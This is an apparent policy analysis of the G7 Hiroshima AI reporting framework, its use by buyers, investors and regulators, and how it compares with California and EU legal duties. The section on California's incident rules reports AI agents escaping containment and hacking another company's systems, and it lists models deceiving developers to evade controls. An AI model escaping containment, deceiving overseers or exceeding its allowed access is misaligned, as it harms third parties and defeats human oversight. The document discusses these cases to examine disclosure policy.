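Terms on warnings and liability belong in a contract because the hospital can enforce them there. If a supplier agrees to warn customers within two days and takes a month, the hospital may have a claim. If the supplier only described this practice in its report, the hospital could complain to the OECD, which might delist the supplier. But contracts are usually private, so the next hospital has to ask for everything again, and a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get it. Small buyers therefore have the most to gain from better public reports.

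The supplier may not be able to answer every question either. Bogen and colleagues found that companies in narrow parts of the market, such as niche application providers, often know little about the providers whose technology they build on. If the chatbot's supplier uses another company's model, the hospital would need to read both companies' reports and make sure one of them accepts responsibility for each kind of failure.

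The hospital could still use the reports to shortlist suppliers and prepare questions for them. A supplier that can't explain who approves its releases would be a poor candidate. A bank choosing a model for its helpline would worry about false statements on fees or fraud, rather than on doses as the hospital would, but it would need its contract to cover much the same things.

Hospitals and banks also have their own checks to make. The OECD's separate guidance on AI due diligence covers both as users and stresses consulting the people an AI system affects at every step, according to OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*. In a hospital, those people would include nurses and patients, and a supplier's report does not replace asking them.

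Salesforce is more optimistic about reporting. Paula Goldman, its chief ethical and humane use officer, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (July 2026) that countries' differing definitions of risk and transparency create compliance problems, and that companies need a common framework and language for explaining how they make AI trustworthy. An earlier Salesforce post, the OECD's *Building a responsible AI future*, says that business customers require responsible practices when they adopt AI. If both points are right, a company that reports well should win more business.

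Salesforce has an interest in this argument, since it has reported in both cycles and contributed to version 2.0. Reporting plausibly saves work, because one public report could spare a supplier from answering similar questions from 50 customers. A competitive advantage is harder to get while customers struggle to tell a strong report from a vague one.

### Investors

A venture capital fund deciding whether to back an AI start-up needs to know how likely a costly failure is, whether the company's controls would prevent it, and who on the board is responsible. A pension fund that owns shares in Microsoft might ask the same questions before voting on the company's directors. The reports can help investors learn about board oversight, but they don't give incident totals or estimate what a failure would cost. The venture fund will usually find no report on the start-up, because few organisations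 have filed one.

The OECD's *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI*, a blog post of 12 October 2026, calls for investors to get involved. According to the post, AI received 61% of all venture capital in 2025. The post argues that people use AI more when they trust it, that wider use creates bigger markets and attracts investment, and that investors can then reward the companies that build safer systems.

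The last step works only if investors can identify those companies. The authors acknowledge that investors have no common disclosure framework or comparable indicators to help them do this. Yet the OECD had published 31 reports under its own disclosure framework ten days earlier.

People can also trust a system that is unsafe. Nurses could trust a chatbot because it sounds confident, even though it gets doses wrong, and its supplier would still attract investment.

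The authors have a stake in the subject. Project Liberty Institute (2026) identifies one as the head of responsible AI at EQT, a large private investor, and another as a member of Omidyar Network. A third is the Institute's director of policy, investment and innovation. The OECD also has a stake, because it wants investors to use its principles.

According to Project Liberty Institute, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI were still considering in June 2026 how to turn those principles and the Hiroshima process into practical guidance for investors. The institute also reports that nine out of ten venture capital firms in a survey it helped to run saw a financial opportunity in responsible AI, though they complained that they lacked shared definitions and practical frameworks. A firm can say this without acting on it, so it would be more telling if one had turned down a profitable company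 because of weak safety practices.

Investors may already be making more use of AICDI, a dataset about companies' adoption of AI, than of the Hiroshima reports. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights promoted a webinar on AICDI with experts from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. One aim was to let investors hear how others had used the data in their analysis and decisions. There seems to be no similar public account of investors using the Hiroshima reports.

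### Regulators and other public bodies

A regulator deciding whether to investigate a supplier needs dated facts about a particular model, including what the company knew about a fault and whom it told, but the reports rarely contain them.

The reports are more useful to a government deciding what a new rule should require, because it needs to know what companies can reasonably do. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI both report some form of security review at least once a year, so a yearly minimum would probably not burden companies of their size much. But some of the companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed wrote their reports for governments and regulators, partly in the hope of influencing regulation. These companies have a reason to present their current practice as good enough. A government that relied only on the reports might require only what the companies that volunteered to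 report already do.

The clearest documented use of the reports by a government is a June 2026 guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry analyses the first-cycle reports to find common points and good practices, but it does so to help other organisations write their own reports.

The Government of Canada's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* is meant to help such firms adopt AI in line with the Hiroshima principles. According to the Japanese ministry's summary, the toolkit lists the reporting framework as a source of technical expertise, but it refers firms looking for trustworthy suppliers to lists of pre-vetted providers and assessment tools. This division makes sense given what the reports contain, but it suggests that even a G7 government does not see them mainly as a way to choose a supplier.

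### Researchers and other developers

Researchers can use the reports, a dated collection of claims from many organisations, to decide which company claims to test. For example, they could check whether a company that was "considering" red-teaming in 2025 had started by its next report. The reports are much less useful for finding out whether red-teaming reduces harm, because they contain few results and come only from organisations that volunteered.

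Among outsiders, researchers have used the reports most visibly. Much of their work so far, including the studies by Bogen and colleagues and by Ema and colleagues, examines the reporting scheme rather than the risks of AI.

Other developers can use the reports to decide which practices to copy. For example, a start-up that finds a fault in one product might adopt Microsoft's practice of "companion cases" and check its other products for the same fault. Microsoft explains how the practice works, but the start-up would also want to know how much staff time it takes and whether it has found any faults. The explanation may still be enough, since the start-up could try the practice for a month and drop it, while a hospital choosing a supplier has to be more careful.

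There is some evidence that reporting organisations read each other's answers. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had looked at other companies' reports and commented on how much the level of detail varied. One suggestion was to limit the length, because long reports are hard to read. The OECD also says that preparing a report helps organisations compare themselves with their peers. This evidence does not show that any company changed a practice because of something it read.

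### Awareness and evidence of use

About half of the respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey were familiar with the reporting framework but did not know it in detail. Given how the researchers found respondents, awareness is probably lower among people who buy software for hospitals. Bogen and colleagues conclude that deployers and users remain largely unfamiliar with the framework, although they could benefit from it significantly.

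According to its appendix, the survey also asked people who knew the framework which information in other organisations' reports was useful for deciding whom to work with, and what was missing. The study does not report how many people named anything, so its statement that the reports can help business customers describes a possibility more than a finding.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments and large deployers consider how a good report could count in a supplier's favour in procurement, partnership or funding decisions. This is probably not yet common, since they saw a need to recommend it.

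There seems to be no public record of anyone making a purchase or an investment because of a report. Buyers seldom publish their reasons, so some may have used the reports without saying so. But the claim that the reports support procurement comes from the companies that write them, and would be much stronger if it came from their customers.

### Benefits inside the reporting organisation

There is better evidence that reporting has internal benefits for the organisations that do it. Several participants told the OECD that the exercise had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed also described better coordination between departments. Bogen and colleagues add that reporting can help an organisation identify gaps and consolidate its policies.

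These accounts agree, but their sources overlap, since all 11 organisations interviewed were among the 20 whose reports the OECD analysed. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists the same benefits on its website but refers readers to the OECD's analysis, so its list is not separate evidence.

The interviews also have limits as evidence. They lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company, and most interviewees had written their company's report, which gave them a reason to think the work worthwhile. One sample question was which aspects of the framework they found beneficial. Some sessions included several companies at once, which might have made people less willing to admit to gaps. But the interviewees spoke as individuals and knew that the researchers would not name them, and they complained freely about unclear and repetitive questions.

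It is therefore fairly plausible that reporting helped some companies work out who does what, but the evidence that it made their AI safer is very weak. Better evidence would include an example of a company finding a gap while writing its report and changing a policy as a result. Bogen and colleagues asked reporting organisations whether the process had encouraged internal changes ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), but their study does not give the totals.

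The benefit probably depends on how an organisation fills in the form. Some interviewees mainly rearranged information that their companies had already published, while others had to collect new data. Several Japanese companies found it a significant challenge to explain the process to the departments involved and coordinate them. The OECD's estimate of three to four hours would hardly cover that work. Most of the benefit probably comes from doing it, but a company can skip it by answering with links.

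Writing a report can improve a company's practice, but the report may still tell outsiders very little. Suppose a compliance officer at the chatbot's supplier has to describe how the company responds to incidents. She finds that the security and product teams each thought the other handled wrong doses. The teams agree on an owner and put someone on call, which makes patients safer, and she writes that the company has "a defined process for responding to incidents". But a company that had made no changes could have written the same sentence, and this company has little reason to disclose that nobody was responsible for wrong doses until recently.

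The two teams would have found the problem even if the OECD had kept the answers private. Publication may still have helped by giving the officer a deadline and her managers a reason to care about the answer, but it may also have made the answer blander. Bogen and colleagues separate internal documentation from public disclosure for a similar reason, noting that public accounts typically contain less detail.

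### How quickly the reports age

A yearly report is a poor way to follow models that change every few months. In 2026 Google DeepMind published or updated a Gemini model card about every three weeks on average.

Publication delays make the problem worse. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every four months and writes its annual report on the day of a release. If the report appears three months later, as many did in October 2026, it will describe the current model for one month, then stay online for another 11 months until the next report replaces it. A hospital that reads it on a random day in that year will rely on information that is nine months old on average.

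An annual report is better suited to describing how a company makes decisions than how its current model behaves. The name of the committee that approves releases may stay the same for years, but a test result can become irrelevant as soon as the supplier changes the model.

Some people Ema and colleagues interviewed doubted that yearly reporting was the right frequency. Bogen and colleagues suggest tying updates to major changes, such as a big jump in capability, use of the system in a new setting or a serious incident. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so companies could already do this.

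Such updates would help the hospital most after an incident, when it urgently needs new information. But unless the OECD defined "major change", each company would decide when it had to report. Reports would also appear on different dates, so a reader comparing two suppliers might have one report from last week and another from last spring. The OECD could keep the yearly report for company policies and ask developers to attach a dated system card whenever they release a major model, which would add little work for those that already publish system cards.

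## Why organisations report, and what legal duties add

Companies might report on their safety practices even if no law required it, according to an argument that economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. If buyers assume the worst of any seller that stays silent, the best sellers will disclose their quality to stand out, and the others will have to follow. If this worked for AI, the G7 could keep reporting voluntary and still receive reports from nearly every developer.

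### How disclosure could spread without a law

Suppose five suppliers each offer the hospital a chatbot. If the hospital knew how safe each one was, it would pay $100,000 for the safest and $80,000, $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000 for the others. Each supplier knows how safe its own chatbot is but the hospital doesn't, so if none reports, the hospital offers each the average, $60,000.

1. The two best suppliers report, because their products are worth more than $60,000.
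2. The hospital realises that only the three weakest are silent and cuts its offer to their average, $40,000.
3. The supplier worth $60,000 now reports, and the offer to the last two falls to $30,000.
4. The supplier worth $40,000 reports too. The hospital can work out that the last one is worth $20,000 even if it says nothing.

Economists call this process unravelling. It stops early if reports are expensive. If each report cost $25,000, the two best suppliers would eventually report, but the third-best would gain only $20,000 by reporting, so it and the two weakest would not report.

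If the hospital can't compare the reports, the process may not start. Suppose the answers are so vague that the hospital credits the best supplier with only a quarter of its lead over the average. Reporting would then raise the hospital's offer to that supplier by $10,000 instead of $40,000, and $10,000 wouldn't cover the cost of the report.

The argument also depends on suppliers telling the truth. If the hospital could not catch a false claim, the weakest supplier could call its chatbot the safest. All five would say the same thing, and the hospital would go back to offering each of them $60,000.

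Buyers also have to notice which suppliers have not reported. Suppose reports are free and truthful, but only a quarter of hospitals know that the scheme exists. The others read a report if a supplier gives them one, and otherwise offer $60,000. Once the three best suppliers have reported, a supplier that has not reported gets $30,000 from the informed hospitals and $60,000 from the rest. That averages $52,500, so the supplier worth $40,000 would lose money by reporting.

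The G7 scheme does poorly on most of these conditions. The OECD does not verify the reports, readers struggle to compare them, and many potential buyers have never heard of them. A hospital can see from the OECD's list who has reported, but it would have to know the industry to notice that Meta is missing. A supplier's silence can also be innocent, since a small firm may never have measured how often its chatbot gets doses wrong.

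The burden of reporting is harder to judge. A few hours of staff time is trivial for OpenAI. Coordinating departments was a bigger burden for several Japanese companies, and according to slides by Ema and colleagues, the deadline also fell close to the end of Japan's financial year in March. Some companies had no written account of their practices to adapt for outsiders. For a company with a serious gap in its practices, the main drawback of reporting would probably be having to admit it.

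### What participants say they want

The University of Tokyo interviews with seven Japanese and four American companies suggest that most participants reported for reasons other than winning customers from less careful competitors. Ema and colleagues found that some hoped to influence regulation, while others wanted international bodies to recognise them as leaders in AI governance, or wanted a stronger brand with the public, including students looking for jobs.

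A company can achieve most of these aims without revealing how it differs from its competitors. The main exception is companies that sell to other businesses, whose customers have reason to read the reports closely and compare them.

Some interviewees also hoped that the scheme would become compatible with national laws, so that they could prepare one set of information for several governments. One said that recognition from shareholders and institutional investors could strongly motivate companies. That would be closer to the economists' argument, but the interviewee was expressing a hope rather than describing existing pressure from investors.

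The interviews can't show why other companies did not report, because the researchers spoke only to organisations that had. They also failed to get interviews with eight of the first 19 organisations to report, including Anthropic and several much smaller ones.

On 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues met in Tokyo with most of the interviewees, Japanese officials and academics, and presented evaluation criteria with a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly to the ranking. The researchers then recommended treating the scheme as "credit for transparency efforts" and handling audits separately. They cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. For example, a company ranked by its number of red-teamers might hire 200 people for an hour each.

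The warning about crude scores is fair, and a new scheme needs participants. But if every report earns the same credit, a supplier with excellent tests gains no more than one that pastes in links. The best supplier then has little reason to reveal more than the minimum, so unravelling can't begin. Credit for taking part can therefore increase the number of reports without making them more informative.

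Business groups want companies' reports to be comparable, but they also want companies to have discretion over reporting. *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), from Business at OECD, which represents business at the OECD, calls the scheme a "promising potential tool" and welcomes comparing how companies address risk. It also stresses that reporting is voluntary and "at the discretion of individual organizations", and it does not mention verification. These positions are compatible unless companies can choose which parts of a question to answer as well as whether to report.

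### Who reported and when

Participation so far does not look much like unravelling. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that informed the questionnaire had reported. Those that had were Amazon (through its cloud business), Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT and OpenAI, plus Google DeepMind if counted separately. OpenText joined them in October 2026.

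Some of the absences are easy to excuse. SaferAI is a non-profit, DFKI is a German research centre, and LNE is a French testing laboratory, so none of them has much reason to describe itself as a developer of advanced AI. But the companies Meta, Mistral AI, Databricks, Leonardo and iGenius knew about the scheme and had not reported by the end of November 2026, so they evidently did not expect that failing to report would harm them much.

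The timing also suggests that government encouragement mattered more than competition. Hersey (2025) recorded in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had agreed before the launch to report. None of them, therefore, was responding to a competitor's report. Only six more organisations had reported by May 2026. Most of the later growth followed the launch of version 2.0 and the G7's invitation to pledge.

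Cohere's delay in reporting shows how weak the competitive pressure to report was. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Sara Hooker, then the company's vice president of research, praised the scheme for standardising some of the questions, but Cohere did not first report until 20 months later.

### Evidence from carbon reporting

Carbon emissions offer a better test of what a legal duty adds, because researchers can measure them without relying on what companies say. Since October 2013, UK-incorporated listed companies have had to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of this requirement in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*.

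The researchers compared emissions from sites owned by these companies with emissions from sites owned by listed companies elsewhere in Europe, which the rule did not cover. In a hypothetical case where emissions fell from 100 to 82 in the first group and from 100 to 90 in the second, they would attribute the extra drop of 8 to the rule. They used verified figures from the EU's emissions trading system, so a company could not improve the result by writing a more flattering report.

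The companies under the rule cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Yet more than two-thirds of them already took part in a voluntary scheme, the Carbon Disclosure Project, and the emissions of individual sites were already public. The rule seems to have worked partly by putting each company's total emissions where investors, customers and journalists would see them. Downar and colleagues suggest that it may also have forced companies to move from partial to full disclosure, which the voluntary scheme had not achieved.

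Other environmental reporting introduced by the same law might have contributed to the cuts, and the researchers could not rule out that companies moved some emissions outside Europe. They also describe a study by Jody Grewal of companies that already reported voluntarily. After 2013, the British companies in that study reported larger cuts than those not subject to the rule, although the figures came from the companies themselves.

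The comparison with AI is imperfect because chatbot safety has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. If a law required every developer to publish an account of its red-teaming, readers might still have no figures to compare. Incident counts would be easier to compare, but only if companies defined incidents in the same way.

Saeri and colleagues see climate reporting as a model for AI reporting. Companies first reported in inconsistent ways, a task force produced a common framework in 2017, and governments later made reporting compulsory. But the British rule came four years before that framework and did not prescribe a single method of calculation. Governments may therefore not need to wait for a finished voluntary standard if they can define what companies must count.

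### The duties in California and the European Union

The California Legislature concluded that voluntary reporting was inadequate. Its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, acknowledges that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but finds that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

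The European Union's AI Act has a broader scope. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show that they comply with the Act's rules for models that can do many different tasks. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) divides the code into baseline requirements for all providers of such models and safety and security requirements for models with "systemic risk". Developers must meet their duties under the Act even if they choose not to sign the code.

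| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if they also have over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and their results | A summary of training content; under the code, summaries of safety frameworks and model reports where needed to reduce systemic risk |
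| Risk thresholds | Companies set their own and must describe how they define and assess them | Under the code, companies set their own risk tiers and justify them to the AI Office |
| Incident deadlines | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour deadline, a suitable authority such as the police | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
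| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for each violation in California. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for new models in August 2026 and will gain it for older models a year later, according to the timetable in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

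Both laws leave companies to set their own thresholds. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the state's bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore choose a weak threshold and comply. But California can fine a company for failing to follow its published framework or for making a materially false statement about it. The OECD itself can at most delist a company that misdescribes its thresholds to it.

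The California law also gives outsiders more ways to discover a problem. Developers must not punish staff who manage critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, and large developers must give these staff a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. A company can redact trade secrets and other sensitive material from its published documents, but it must generally explain why and keep the full text for five years. In a G7 report, a company can leave confidential material out, and readers may not know that anything is missing.

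Legal duties also make publication dates enforceable. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model. If California's law had applied, Google would have had to publish a safety summary by the day of release. The law exempts releases made mainly for evaluation, and Google might have argued that its experimental version qualified, but that would be hard to argue about a model so widely available.

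### Which incidents the laws cover

A hospital would find California's incident rules much less helpful. The law covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
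- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. If a chatbot recommended the wrong dose and a patient died, the death would almost certainly fall outside all four categories.

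EU rules cover harm of a more ordinary kind. Their definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to someone's death. The code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to health. A death from a wrong dose could trigger the 10-day deadline if the chatbot ran on a model with systemic risk. If a nurse caught the mistake in time, the supplier would probably not have to report it.

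The gap in California's definition mattered within a year. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but the state said the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A company's agents could escape its control and break into another company's systems, and the company would have no duty to tell the state if nobody was hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill.

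*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It describes the law as a first step that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and lets public bodies check the results. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports. In December 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill for stronger safeguards and "speed limits" on AI, according to CBS News (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

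Even when a company has to report an incident, the hospital may not find out. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary that combines the incidents it has reviewed and removes identifying details. The summary could provide the incident count that the G7 reports lack, but it would not show which suppliers had the incidents.

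### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

Legal duties can lead a company that already reported voluntarily to disclose more. OpenAI (2026), for example, published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to address specific regulatory obligations, including those in California and the EU.

OpenAI named two capability levels in its 2025 answers to the G7 questions on identifying risks, but did not define them. The Frontier Governance Framework describes three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. It also gives examples of what a model at each tier could do. A model in the second cyber tier, for instance, substantially helps small organisations by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

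The law is only partly responsible for this. The upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons closely match the High and Critical definitions already in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. A legal duty can therefore help just by requiring a company to put existing information where regulators and the public will look for it.

Other parts seem to come more from the law. The new framework covers severe harm from as few as 51 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident, which is close to California's definition. The Preparedness Framework has a much higher threshold, starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI had also dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the new framework includes harmful manipulation, one of the risks that the EU code specifies. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it.

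OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is more useful than a promise to test carefully because it describes a decision OpenAI has made, although the framework does not name the models.

OpenAI told the OECD in 2025 that it shared information about incidents "when appropriate". The new framework describes a response plan under which staff judge the severity of a possible incident, investigate it and check whether any law requires a report. OpenAI says it will submit any required report within the deadline. But the framework does not include the plan's definition of an incident, so a hospital still couldn't tell whether a wrong dose would count.

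The framework also clarifies OpenAI's responsibilities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and will publish and justify material changes to the framework within 30 days. A yearly G7 report could miss several such changes.

OpenAI disclosed more about outside testing in its voluntary report than in its legal framework. In the report, it named four outside testers of its models. In the framework, it names no outside tester of a particular model and says only that it "may" use independent evaluators. The documents have different purposes, and California requires the details of outside testing in the report on each model. But fines for breaking a published framework also give companies a reason to promise less in it.

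### Whether the G7 reports are still worth having

The argument that binding rules make the reports redundant is strongest for the largest developers. They must now publish frameworks and model reports or face legal penalties, so their G7 answers on thresholds will often repeat material that a court can already hold them to. The laws also apply to companies that have ignored the G7 scheme. Meta refused to sign the EU code in 2025 and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but the Act binds any developer that offers covered models in the EU, including these two and Chinese companies.

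According to Hersey, Lisa Soder of the policy group Interface told the Paris summit that companies' earlier safety commitments were weakened by phrases such as "we may decide", and she called for legislation to back such commitments. Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the AI company Silo AI, thought voluntary commitments could help bridge the gap to legislation, but complained that they added to the demands on developers.

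More legislation is already in place or on the way. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from an American think tank, lists New York and Illinois alongside California as states with such laws. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules. This weakens one argument for keeping disclosure voluntary, since a law can require companies to explain their practices without prescribing them.

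California's main duties probably apply to only about four of the 35 organisations that had reported under version 2.0 by the end of November 2026. Most of the others are Japanese technology groups, French service firms and small consultancies that have never trained a model on the scale those duties cover. A hospital buying a chatbot from one of them would find nothing about it in a California safety framework. EU law covers more of these organisations, but much of the documentation it requires goes to regulators or customers, not the public.

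*Bridging frameworks*, a September 2026 OECD blog post by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, argues that the G7 scheme complements EU law because it is voluntary and public. It cites a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 touch on EU requirements and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, align strongly or partially. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU could reuse much of it but would still have to write many answers from scratch.

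Hersey noted that EU legislation had already shaped the way many of the first reporters described their governance. If companies organise their practices around the law and then summarise them for the OECD, the G7 report would take little extra work. That would remove one obstacle to reporting, but it would give companies no reason to reveal anything new.

Governments could give organisations a reason to report. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign the EU code get a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty. The G7 scheme offers no comparable benefit. California lets developers meet its incident rules by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved, but they cannot substitute a G7 report.

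The reports are probably most useful to governments without such laws. These governments can ask local companies the framework's common questions and read the answers that multinational companies have already given. The OECD would do better to ask the few developers covered by the strictest laws for the information those laws keep confidential, starting with the number of serious incidents each company has reported.
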